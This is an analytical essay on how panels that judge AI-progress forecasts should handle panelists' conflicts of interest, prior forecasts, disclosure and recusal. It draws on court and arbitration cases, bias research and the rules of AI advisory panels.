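The best-known American dispute over a judge's earlier statements concerns *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 Supreme Court case about the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity. Before joining the Court, William Rehnquist had told a Senate subcommittee, as a senior Justice Department official, that the plaintiffs had no claim a court could hear. He then joined the 5–4 majority that reached the same conclusion. Without his vote, the Court would have split 4–4, and a lower court's ruling for the plaintiffs would have stood.

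The plaintiffs asked Rehnquist to withdraw, and he refused in a memorandum that lawyers still cite. He argued that a justice whose mind was a complete blank on constitutional questions would show "lack of qualification, not lack of bias". He pointed to Justice Hugo Black, who as a senator had helped write the Fair Labor Standards Act and later sat in the case that upheld it. Rehnquist also stressed that nobody can stand in for an absent Supreme Court justice.

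The argument about blank minds defends general opinions well, but it defends Rehnquist's own conduct less well, since his testimony had addressed that very lawsuit. The point about substitutes hardly applies to a forecasting panel, which can appoint some in advance. Congress rewrote the disqualification statute in 1974, and the new version covered judges who had expressed an opinion on the merits of the particular case while working for the government. That rule would probably have disqualified Rehnquist, and it makes nearly the same distinction as the IBA.

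In *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota rule that barred candidates for judge from announcing their views on disputed legal and political issues. In the majority opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished three meanings of impartiality: lack of bias towards either party, lack of any preconception about the legal issue, and willingness to reconsider a view. He thought a lack of preconceptions was neither achievable nor desirable, and quoted Rehnquist's memorandum in support. The case concerned candidates' freedom of speech, so it doesn't settle when a sitting judge must withdraw. But the distinction is useful for a forecast panel, which can reasonably require panelists to treat labs fairly and be willing to change their minds without requiring them to have no expectations about AI.

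In the arbitration *Urbaser v. Argentina*, a dispute over a water concession, the investors challenged Campbell McLachlan, a law professor whom Argentina had appointed to the panel. They objected that he had published views unfavorable to them on legal questions the case was likely to raise. The other two arbitrators rejected the challenge in 2010. They accepted that scholars can change their minds when they hear a case argued, and worried that disqualifying arbitrators for such views would exclude almost every academic who had written anything useful.

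In *CC/Devas v. India*, India challenged two arbitrators in 2013 over their earlier readings of treaty language on a state's "essential security interests". Marc Lalonde had joined two awards that adopted the disputed reading. Francisco Orrego Vicuña had joined three and had defended the reading in an academic article after other arbitrators criticised it. Peter Tomka, the president of the International Court of Justice, decided the challenges. He removed Orrego Vicuña and kept Lalonde.

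Orrego Vicuña had ruled the same way three times and then answered his critics in print, so an outsider could reasonably doubt that he would rule differently the fourth time. An AI researcher who has spent five years arguing in print, against named opponents, that language models can't do original research is closer to his position when judging whether a language model has done so. A researcher who has written one sceptical paper about a benchmark is more like Lalonde or McLachlan.

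### What prior beliefs do to evidence

Experiments show that experts rate evidence partly by whether they like the conclusion. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 journal reviewers to referee one of several versions of a manuscript, which all described the same experimental procedure but reported different results or none. Reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical outlook. They also agreed poorly with one another about the manuscripts' quality.

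Koehler (1993) found the same tendency in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, which studied science graduate students and, separately, practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups gave higher marks to research reports that agreed with them, and among the students the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. The effect was also larger for broad judgments, such as overall methodological quality, than for narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) gave psychologists invented study abstracts, and the psychologists also gave higher ratings to findings that matched their prior beliefs.

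Some other results are more encouraging. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) tested whether people hold their political views more strongly after reading evidence against them, and found that they generally moved towards the evidence. *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* (Kahan and colleagues, 2016) gave judges and members of the public problems in interpreting statutes. The public split according to their cultural values, while judges with different values mostly agreed. On questions outside the law, the judges split by their values too. AI experts may similarly be more reliable when they apply a written criterion than when they decide what "best researchers" ought to mean, though nobody seems to have tested this.

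Part of the effect may be sound reasoning, as Koehler pointed out. Suppose a lab demonstrates its automated researcher. If the system is good enough, the demonstration will succeed. If it isn't, there is still a 10% chance of success, perhaps because the model had seen the problems in training. After a successful demonstration, a panelist who previously thought the system had a 50% chance of being good enough should think it 91% likely, while one who started at 5% should reach only 34%. The first will vote yes and the second no, though both have reasoned correctly.

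A second, independent demonstration would raise the sceptic's estimate to 84% and the other panelist's to 99%. More evidence therefore helps more than a rule against prior opinions would. Koehler's finding about narrow judgments also suggests asking panelists whether each test was sound before asking whether the milestone was reached.

### People who marked their own forecasts

People who judge their own forecasts have both a motive to rule them correct and a prior belief that they are. Several people have done this in public. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about what technology would be like in 2009. In 2010 he graded 147 of them and counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, so by his own count 86% were entirely or essentially correct.

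Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them. *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) reports 531 ratings. Volunteers chose "true" 146 times and "weakly true" 82 times, or 43% in total. They chose "false" or "weakly false" 230 times and couldn't decide 73 times. The success rate is 50% if the undecided ratings are excluded.

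Much of the gap of more than 35 percentage points probably comes from phrases like "most" or "widely used", which a prediction's author can read generously without lying. The two exercises also divided the predictions differently, and the volunteers may have misunderstood some of them or disliked Kurzweil's optimism, but these effects would have to be very large to explain a gap of that size.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that by June 2025 an AI image generator would be able to handle prompts with several linked details, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. He would win if, for at least three of five prompts, at least one of ten images got every detail right.

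Three months later Alexander declared victory, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen's operators didn't allow pictures of people, so robots had replaced the humans in the prompts. Readers objected to the substitution and said some details were wrong, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 Alexander declared victory again on much stronger evidence, using pictures from a newer OpenAI model.

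The first verdict was wrong even though the forecast came true. If the deadline had been the end of 2022, Alexander would have resolved the question incorrectly. People caught the error because anyone could compare the pictures with the prompts. That kind of public check won't be possible when a lab's internal records are the main evidence.

A judge can also rule against his own interest, as the economist Bryan Caplan did. ChatGPT had recently earned a D on one of Caplan's economics exams when, in January 2023, he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn an A on at least five of six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. Caplan would mark the answers. In March, he gave GPT-4 an A on a newer exam and told readers that he now expected to lose.

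Caplan stood to lose money and his long record of winning public bets, so his case is good evidence that a conflicted judge can be fair. It is weaker evidence that conflicted judges usually are, because he already had a marking scheme for students, and people who offer to settle their own bets in public probably care more than most about a reputation for honesty.

Self-graders can also change their marks for good reasons. The AI Futures Project first judged that AI progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later put the pace at roughly 70–90%. AI advanced quickly in 2026, which could easily explain the increase. But unlike Kurzweil's readers, readers who suspect the group of favouring its own scenario have no second set of graders to compare it with.

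### What a matching verdict does for a forecaster's score

A panelist who has forecast a 90% chance of yes on the question the panel must now judge has a motive to vote yes. Their Brier score will be (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the verdict is yes and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is no, so a yes verdict improves their score by 0.80. If the other eight panelists are undecided, the panelist has a 27% chance of casting the deciding vote, so voting yes instead of no improves their expected score by 0.80 × 0.27, or about 0.22.

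For any forecast *f*, the difference between the two scores is *f*² − (1 − *f*)², which simplifies to 2*f* − 1.

| Forecast of yes | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected gain from voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

A gain of 0.22 is large for one question, since someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by answering 50%. Averaged over a tournament of 50 questions, it is only 0.004, which matters only if the leaders are very close. A panelist who forecast 50% can't improve their score by ruling either way, even if they feel strongly about AI.

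Most of the temptation arises after the forecast is on record. A panelist who planned from the start to vote yes regardless of the evidence would raise the chance of a yes verdict only from 50% to 64%. Their best forecast would then be 64%, which would improve their expected score by about 0.02, from 0.25 to 0.23. For a panelist who has already forecast 90%, the expected score differs by 0.22 depending on how they vote. Organisers who want to find the panelists under most pressure should therefore look for confident forecasts, especially ones that now look wrong.

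### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has the same people forecast and judge by design. It surveys AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, in which 339 experts took part. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of participation, and accurate forecasts can win additional prizes.

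One question describes AI in 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can surpass the best human minds. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel will choose each scenario as the best match when the organisers ask in December 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question on AGI added in a spring 2026 survey. The question is whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined by comparing AI with strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it around 2050.

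Where no reliable figure exists, the organisers also plan to ask panelists for a "nowcast", their best estimate of the true value on the day the question resolves, and to score the earlier forecasts against it.

Murphy and colleagues chose this design partly because they want to pay people for accuracy, which requires an answer to score against. A flat fee, they argue, gives respondents little incentive to think hard or report what they really believe. They prefer outside data where it exists. Where it doesn't, they defend using pooled expert estimates by citing earlier research in which similar estimates proved accurate in hindsight.

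They also plan to reward the judging itself. One candidate method, reciprocal scoring, asks people to predict what other well-informed people will estimate and pays them for getting close. A panelist who skews a nowcast to protect an old forecast would then lose money on the nowcast. But this method rewards agreement with the group, so a panelist who expects everyone else to be too generous to AI would make more money by being too generous as well.

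Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, has defended the question about progress with the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what the others will say is still useful, because that forecast is separate from his own opinion and the organisers can score it.

Critics have objected that a forecast of the panel's verdict is not a forecast of AI progress, for the reason titotal's example illustrated. Respondents may also confuse a share with a probability. They should answer 30% if their best guess is that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", whether or not they are certain of it. The paper originally reported the average answer of 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but the wording was later changed.

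A more basic worry is that people who predicted slow progress will be biased in how they see 2030, as well as in what they tell the organisers. The three scenarios leave plenty of room for this bias because each one covers novels, household robots, software and scientific research. A panelist who sees rapid progress in software and slow progress in robots must decide which counts for more.

The panel's size protects it against individual self-interest. One vote among 339 moves the share choosing "rapid" by 0.3 percentage points. Suppose a panelist forecast 23% and the actual share is heading for 40%. Under squared error, the rule the paper gives for such estimates, withholding one vote for "rapid" would improve the panelist's score by about 0.001, less than a hundredth of what a panelist could gain on the panel of nine. One vote would decide the AGI question, which depends on a majority,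 about 4% of the time if every other panelist were equally likely to say yes or no, and only 0.3% of the time if every possible number of yes votes were equally likely.

A large panel offers much less protection against a bias that many panelists share. Of LEAP's 76 industry experts, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Suppose all 20 said that AGI exists and each of the panel's other 319 experts tossed a coin. A majority would say yes about 87% of the time instead of 50%. That model is extreme, because real panelists respond to the same evidence. If every possible split among the 319 were equally likely, the 20 would raise the chance of a yes majority only to 53%.

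There is little sign so far that industry experts think as a bloc, since their forecasts in the first three surveys differed only slightly from those of academics and policy experts. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited to the first survey but only 8% of those who responded, so the organisers weighted the answers to raise their share to 16%. That is sensible for a survey meant to represent the field. But if the organisers weight the 2030 verdict in the same way, each lab employee's judgment will count for roughly twice as much as it otherwise would, on a question in which the labs have an interest.

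### Separating forecasters from judges

For some questions, LEAP already uses a different rule, a partition rule, under which nobody judges a question they have forecast. If the usual data on self-driving taxi trips, employment or scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath become unavailable, the Forecasting Research Institute will decide the outcome with help from at least three specialists from outside the panel.

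Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which members of a group must choose one of themselves for a prize. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, call a method impartial if no member's vote can affect whether that member wins. They proved that when each person nominates one other person, no impartial method can guarantee both that someone nominated by everyone else will win and that someone with no nominations will lose.

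Alon, Fischer, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Sum of Us*, studied a simple impartial method that splits the group at random and lets one half choose a winner from the other. Voters can't improve their own chances because they aren't eligible to win, but this may exclude the best candidate. The most popular candidate has a one in two chance of being eligible, and on average half of that candidate's supporters will be in the voting half. On average, the winner therefore gets at least a quarter of the votes that the most popular candidate would have received from the whole group.

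Forecasting tournaments have many questions, so experts can forecast some and judge others. Suppose 18 experts face 20 questions. Nine forecast the first ten and judge the second ten, and the other nine do the reverse. Every expert forecasts, every question has a panel of nine, and no panelist's vote changes the score of their own forecasts.

The arrangement can still fail if both groups compete for the same prize. Suppose Ann, in the first group, has finished with an average Brier score of 0.150. Ben, in the second group, has averaged 0.140 over nine questions and has forecast 90% on the tenth, which Ann is about to judge. If she rules yes, Ben will win with an average of 0.127, but a no would raise his average to 0.207 and make her the winner. The organiser can fix this by giving each group its own prize, just as impartial methods for choosing several winners fill some places from each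 half.

Related questions cause a similar problem. An expert who forecast that AI would automate most software engineering by 2030 has a reason to care how a panel rules on automated AI research by 2030, because one verdict will influence how people see the other. The organiser should therefore assign whole topics to each group rather than individual questions.

Each question then gets only nine forecasts instead of 18. If the experts' errors were independent, the error of the average forecast would typically be about 41% larger. In practice the increase is probably much smaller, because experts read the same papers and tend to make similar errors.

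A partition removes the incentive that comes from scores but doesn't change what panelists believe. It also doesn't cover someone who stayed out of the tournament but predicted the same outcome on a podcast. Extending the rule to every public prediction would exclude the people who study AI progress, so for those statements the organiser has to distinguish between general views on an issue and statements about the specific question being judged. Experts should choose between forecasting and judging before the tournament opens, because deleting a forecast later would cancel its score but wouldn't undo having told thousands of readers that the answer is 90% yes.

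## What panelists must disclose, and what disclosure achieves

An organiser can apply rules about panelists' shares, jobs and forecasts only to those it knows about. Most of that information has to come from the panelists, so the organiser must decide what to ask, how to check the answers and who may read them.

### A lower bar than stepping aside

In arbitration, a tie can be worth disclosing without being serious enough to remove anyone. The International Bar Association's guidelines require arbitrators to disclose facts that might raise doubts about their impartiality in the eyes of the parties. Removal depends on a stricter test, which is whether a reasonable, informed observer would have those doubts. Arbitrators who are unsure whether to disclose something should disclose it.

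People are badly placed to judge whether their own ties matter, so the guidelines leave that decision to others. Under the guidelines, an arbitrator can also disclose a tie and still be impartial, because arbitrators who doubted their own impartiality would have had to decline the case.

Arbitrators must also make reasonable enquiries into their own ties, and one who hasn't done so can't use ignorance of a conflict as an excuse. The duty lasts until the case ends, and an arbitrator can't escape it by announcing at the start that conflicts may arise later.

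Under the 2024 guidelines, the parties have to do some research too, because the 30-day limit for objecting also applies to a party that didn't know of a tie but could have discovered it through a reasonable enquiry. That would be harsh on forecasters, few of whom will research nine panelists they don't know. The organiser should do the research for them, and can decide what to include on the form by considering what would bother a forecaster who stood to lose from the panelist's vote.

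### The form

The declarations published by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in food, are a good starting point. A management board member's entry in EFSA's *Declaration of interests* (2026) gives the period, organisation, subject and effect on the member's annual earnings. The headings include investments, managerial roles and seats on scientific advisory bodies. Another declaration (EFSA, 2025) has further headings for consultancy, research funding and intellectual property, and a line on whether an interest belongs to a close relative.

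A forecasting panel needs most of these, plus headings for bets, forecasts and public statements.

| Heading | What the panelist enters | How far back | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Employers, board seats, unpaid advisory roles, job offers | Five years, plus any earlier job at an interested lab | Organisation and dates |
| Shares and options | Company, value, whether the panelist can sell | Current holdings, plus sales in the past year | Company and a range of values |
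| Fees, grants and free computing time | Payer, amount, share of income or group budget, renewal date | Five years | Payer and share |
| Promises to a lab | Agreements to keep secrets or avoid criticism | Any still in force | Company and type of promise |
| Family | A partner's ties in full; whether parents or siblings work for an interested lab or own a large part of it | Current | The tie, without the relative's name |
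| Bets | Bets and prediction-market contracts on this or a related question | No limit | Everything |
| Forecasts | Probability, date and place of publication | No limit | Everything |
| Public statements | Links to statements that already answer the question, and a short summary of general views | No limit | Everything |
| Colleagues | Co-authors, supervisors and students among the forecasters | Five years for co-authors, no limit for the others | Names |

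The organiser should attach a list of the interested labs, because panelists may not realise that a supplier or part-owner counts.

The five-year cut-off is a compromise. The IBA uses three years for many kinds of past work, while AIS (2026), a report by an academic society, the Association for Information Systems, lists co-authorship in the last five years as a possible conflict between authors and reviewers. Nobody seems to have measured when an old tie stops affecting judgment. Forecasts and bets need no cut-off because they don't become less relevant with age, as an old job might. A prediction made in 2024 about the end of 2030 matters most in January 2031, when the panel decides whether it was right.

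Disclosing colleagues matters most when panelists rate forecasters' reasoning. AIS also warns about "reciprocal handling", in which two academics act as editors for each other's papers at the same time. Splitting experts into two groups that judge each other's topics creates the same opportunity to trade favours, so the organiser should check which panelists are judging each other's forecasts.

### Two completed forms

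Two members of the panel of nine might have filled in their forms like this in December 2030, a month before the vote.

| Heading | Former employee of the claiming lab | Panelist who forecast yes |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Research engineer at the lab, March 2025 to August 2029; now teaches at a university | Professor of computer science since 2021 |
| Shares and options | $240,000 of the lab's listed shares, free to sell | Index funds only |
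| Fees, grants and free computing time | None | None |
| Promises to a lab | Must keep technical secrets; may criticise the lab | None |
| Family | None | None |
| Bets | None | None |
| Forecasts | None | 85% yes in May 2027; 90% yes in March 2029 |
| Public statements | Said in a 2028 talk that AI was speeding up the lab's research | Wrote in 2029 that the milestone was almost certain to arrive on time |
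| Colleagues | Two forecasters are former teammates, but not co-authors | Published a paper with one forecaster in 2028 |

The former employee's shares are worth more than the $100,000 threshold suggested earlier, so the organiser would ask them to sell the shares before seeing any evidence, or to stand down. A purely financial form would show no conflict for the professor, even though the professor has twice said publicly, with growing confidence, what the verdict should be.

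Panelists should write "none" instead of leaving a box empty. Otherwise the organiser can't tell whether someone has no bets or skipped the question.

### Checking and renewing the answers

Someone other than the panelists should spend an hour or two on each form, comparing it with the panelist's CV, the funding statements in their papers and their public forecasting profiles. The organiser can also send the names to the interested labs and ask whether they employ, pay or have given shares to any of them. Asking the labs is particularly useful for private shares, which outsiders can't look up. A lab might still not report its ties to a friendly panelist, but it can't easily claim later that it wasn't asked. Parties to an arbitration have a similar duty to report their relationships with an arbitrator.

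The form should state the penalties for leaving something out. For academic journals, AIS suggests penalties ranging from a warning to removal from an editorial board. A forecasting organiser could publish a correction for an honest mistake and remove a panelist who hid a bet.

Disclosure forms go out of date quickly. Suppose each panelist has a 15% chance each year of gaining a new tie, such as a grant or a job offer. After four years, 48% of panelists will have at least one new tie, which is about four people on a panel of nine. The chance that all nine original forms are still accurate is 0.3%.

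The European Chemicals Agency's procedure *Prevention and Management of potential Conflicts of Interest* (2026) has core members of some working groups declare their interests every year and flexible members declare theirs at the start of each meeting. A panel that waits years to judge its question needs both kinds of declaration. Panelists can renew their declarations every January, report changes within two weeks, and confirm the declarations just before they see the evidence.

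### When a secrecy agreement forbids disclosure

Some panelists can't complete the disclosure form without breaching confidentiality. The IBA requires arbitrators to decline the appointment or resign if professional secrecy or similar duties prevent them from disclosing something they should.

Most lab staff can name their employer without revealing how its models work. A consultant whose client insists on secrecy has to get the client's permission to disclose or turn down the seat. An employee of a rival lab may know that the lab has an unreleased system that could change who reached the milestone first. They could ask the lab for permission to disclose "confidential knowledge of a competing system" and nothing more. If the lab refuses, they should turn down the seat, and the organiser should accept that without asking why, since the answer might reveal the secret.

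A panelist may have signed an agreement that they aren't allowed to disclose. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and never to acknowledge the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former staff from most of these promises. An organiser can catch similar agreements by asking panelists if there is anything relevant they aren't free to disclose. A panelist who answers yes and can't get permission to explain shouldn't serve.

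English law is a little more flexible about secrecy. The leading case, the UK Supreme Court's *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020), arose from the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Halliburton, which had provided services on the rig, settled the claims against it and asked its insurer, Chubb, to pay. Chubb refused, and the dispute went to three arbitrators. The two sides couldn't agree on a chairman, so the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, whom Chubb had proposed.

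Rokison later accepted two more appointments in disputes over the same disaster without telling Halliburton. In one, Chubb had appointed him to hear a similar claim by the rig's owner, Transocean. Chubb, unlike Halliburton, could therefore have learned how Rokison was responding to arguments that would come up again in Halliburton's case. When Halliburton found out, it asked the courts to remove him.

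The Supreme Court decided that Rokison had broken a legal duty to disclose the Chubb appointment, but let him stay. It judged whether he had to disclose by the circumstances when the duty arose, but judged the risk of bias by what was known when the High Court heard the request to remove him. By then, Rokison had explained that a preliminary issue would probably settle the later cases, and had offered to consider resigning from them if it didn't. He had received no secret payment, and the law on disclosure had been unclear. An AI panelist who privately evaluates a lab's system while also judging that lab's milestone would be in a similar position, but after *Halliburton* would find it harder to plead that the duty was unclear.

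The court also held that the duty to disclose doesn't override confidentiality, so an arbitrator needs consent to reveal confidential information, although the custom of the field may imply that consent. One of the judges, Lady Arden, added that an arbitrator can usually disclose another appointment by naming only the party common to both cases. If the arbitrator can't disclose even that, the IBA's rule on declining still applies.

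Parliament has since written the duty into statute. Section 2 of the *Arbitration Act 2025*, in force since August 1, 2025, requires arbitrators to disclose circumstances they know of, or ought reasonably to know of, that might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts about their impartiality. According to the Act's official notes, the duty starts when a possible arbitrator is approached, continues after the appointment, and applies even if the parties agree to drop it. The Act doesn't govern forecasting panels, but an organiser could copy its wording almost unchanged.

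### Why disclosure can backfire

A complete, accurate disclosure form may still not make the verdict fairer. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate how much money was in several jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely and then suggest a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high.

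| How the adviser earned more | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, without the estimator's knowledge | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, with the estimator's knowledge | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the biased advice $4.00 higher. The estimators discounted it by only $2.67 more, so their own estimates rose by $1.33. Disclosure also lowered the estimators' earnings and raised the advisers'.

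The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, again found that disclosure made advice more biased, and found evidence for both explanations.

Other experiments have found disclosure less harmful, and sometimes helpful. The advisers with the coin jars couldn't refuse the payment that biased them, but in the three experiments in Sah and Loewenstein (2014), *Nothing to Declare*, advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict. When they had to disclose conflicts, or could choose to, more of them avoided the conflict so that they could declare none. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported their result in their title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest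 disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that the effect depended on the setting, and that disclosure reduced bias where advisers felt a strong duty to put clients first.

For an AI panel, the results suggest that the disclosure form does most good before anyone votes. A researcher who knows that a prediction-market contract will appear next to their name can sell it or decline the seat. They can't undo a past forecast, though, and few will leave a job to serve on a panel. Panelists who keep such conflicts are more like the advisers with the coin jars, and might well argue harder once everyone knows which side they favour. But the effect may be weaker because, unlike participants in a laboratory game, they have reputations to protect.

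Disclosure can also put pressure on the people who hear it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but were more likely to follow it, partly because rejecting it would have looked like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. An organiser should therefore collect votes privately and circulate the disclosure forms itself, rather than have panelists announce their conflicts in a meeting.

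Readers may ignore what panelists disclose. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial at a medical journal in which some reviewers, chosen at random, received the authors' full disclosures. They rated the papers about the same as reviewers who hadn't seen the disclosures. Perhaps they found the disclosed ties harmless, but an organiser shouldn't count on readers to correct a verdict for the panelists' interests.

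### How hidden ties come to light

Outsiders can use disclosures to catch conflicts that the people filing them have missed or ignored. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation (Grimaldi, Jones and Palazzolo, 2021, *131 Federal Judges Broke the Law by Hearing Cases Where They Had a Financial Interest*) compared the annual financial reports of about 700 American judges who owned shares in large companies with tens of thousands of civil cases. The judges had reported the shares correctly, and the court records were public, but nobody had systematically compared the two.

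About two-thirds of these judges' rulings on contested motions favoured their own or their family's financial interests. That doesn't prove the shares swayed them, since large companies may win most such motions anyway. After the *Journal* contacted them, 56 judges had court clerks notify the parties in 329 cases that the judge should have withdrawn.

In 2022 Congress passed the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act, which requires the courts to put judges' financial reports in a searchable online database within 90 days of filing. Judges must also report share trades worth more than $1,000 within 45 days. For a forecast panel, a spreadsheet with one row per tie would be more useful than scanned PDFs, because anyone could match it against the list of interested labs.

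The people who run a test or a panel can also have undisclosed ties. In November 2024 Epoch AI released its FrontierMath benchmark without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper that same month. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems hadn't known about the funding.

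OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. The arbitrators' rule on secrecy would have required Epoch to turn down the contract.

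Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the outset about funding and access to data. It also prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive, which allows a cleaner test than disclosure alone. People who forecast FrontierMath scores before the disclosure didn't know that one of the labs they were forecasting had paid for the test. The organiser of a panel should therefore also fill in a disclosure form, listing its funders, the amounts they gave and any access they received.

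### What the UN, EU and IPCC require

Three large scientific panels have handled declarations of interest differently. Two advise on AI, and the third, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), reviews climate research for governments.

| | UN scientific panel on AI | EU AI Act scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ties | Must disclose them | No jobs at AI providers, and no contracts with them that could affect independence; must declare other interests | Must disclose them |
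| When members declare | At nomination, then on an ongoing basis | On applying, before appointment and whenever circumstances change | Before appointment, with later updates |
| Who checks | The founding resolution names nobody | The panel's secretariat | A standing committee |
| Who sees individual declarations | Not in the panel's July 2026 report | The public | Confidential |

The UN panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the UN's *FAQ*. In April 2025, before governments had agreed on the panel's rules, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended excluding people with current ties to industry or government from its main expert committee. The proposal would have allowed former employees to serve on the committee and up to three experts with industry ties to join each working group.

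Governments chose disclosure instead. A June draft from the UN (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), dropped that wording but made it compulsory to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality. It doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the resolution also left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure.

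The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the report named the panel's funders without giving amounts or conditions and included no declarations of members' interests. They didn't regard this as evidence that industry had captured the panel, but they wanted full individual declarations and a standing committee with rules on recusal. Their own article includes a useful example of disclosure, stating that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that the website that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network, which is also linked to one of the panel's funders.

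In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. A donor's investments don't show that any member's judgment was biased, but the UN could have argued this much more convincingly if it had disclosed the ties before the article did and explained how it was managing them.

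The EU's rules are the most useful model for a public forecast panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows a panel of up to 60 experts and requires them to declare any interest that people might reasonably think compromises their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The secretariat must publish the declarations, and the EU's AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules. The panel met in person for the first time on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

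The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* quotes an earlier draft as banning any financial or other interest in an AI provider. The final text bans jobs and certain contracts, so an expert who owns shares in a provider has to declare them but isn't automatically excluded. The regulation still requires independence from AI providers, which gives the Commission grounds to reject someone with a large holding.

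The IPCC's confidential approach is defensible because people may be more candid about their finances, and more willing to serve, if only a committee will read the details. But the public must then trust that committee, and a small forecasting organiser that may itself take money from AI companies would find it hard to earn that trust. Publishing panelists' ties while keeping exact amounts and relatives' names private would preserve most of the benefit of confidentiality.

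The IPCC also separates conflicts of interest from bias. Under its 2011 policy, a strongly held view isn't a conflict if the person doesn't stand to gain from it. The IPCC deals with such views by choosing author teams with a balance of perspectives. A forecast panel can do the same for panelists' general opinions about AI, but not for their recorded forecasts.

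## When a panelist must step aside, and who replaces them

Once the disclosure forms are in, somebody has to decide who stays on the panel and who fills any empty seats.

### From a private doubt to a ruling

Panelists first decide for themselves whether to step aside. Like arbitrators under the IBA guidelines, they should withdraw if they have any doubt about their own impartiality, and the organiser shouldn't ask for reasons. A panelist who has fallen out with a lab's chief scientist will withdraw more readily if they don't have to describe the quarrel.

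If the panelist has no doubts about their own impartiality, someone else applies the reasonable observer test. Nobody has to prove bias, and under the IBA guidelines the decision must not depend on the stage of the case, even though a late withdrawal is disruptive.

A panelist who fails the test may still serve with a waiver, unless the tie is one of the few that cannot be waived. A forecasting organiser who grants a waiver should name the tie, explain why no one without a tie could fill the seat, and limit the waiver to one question.

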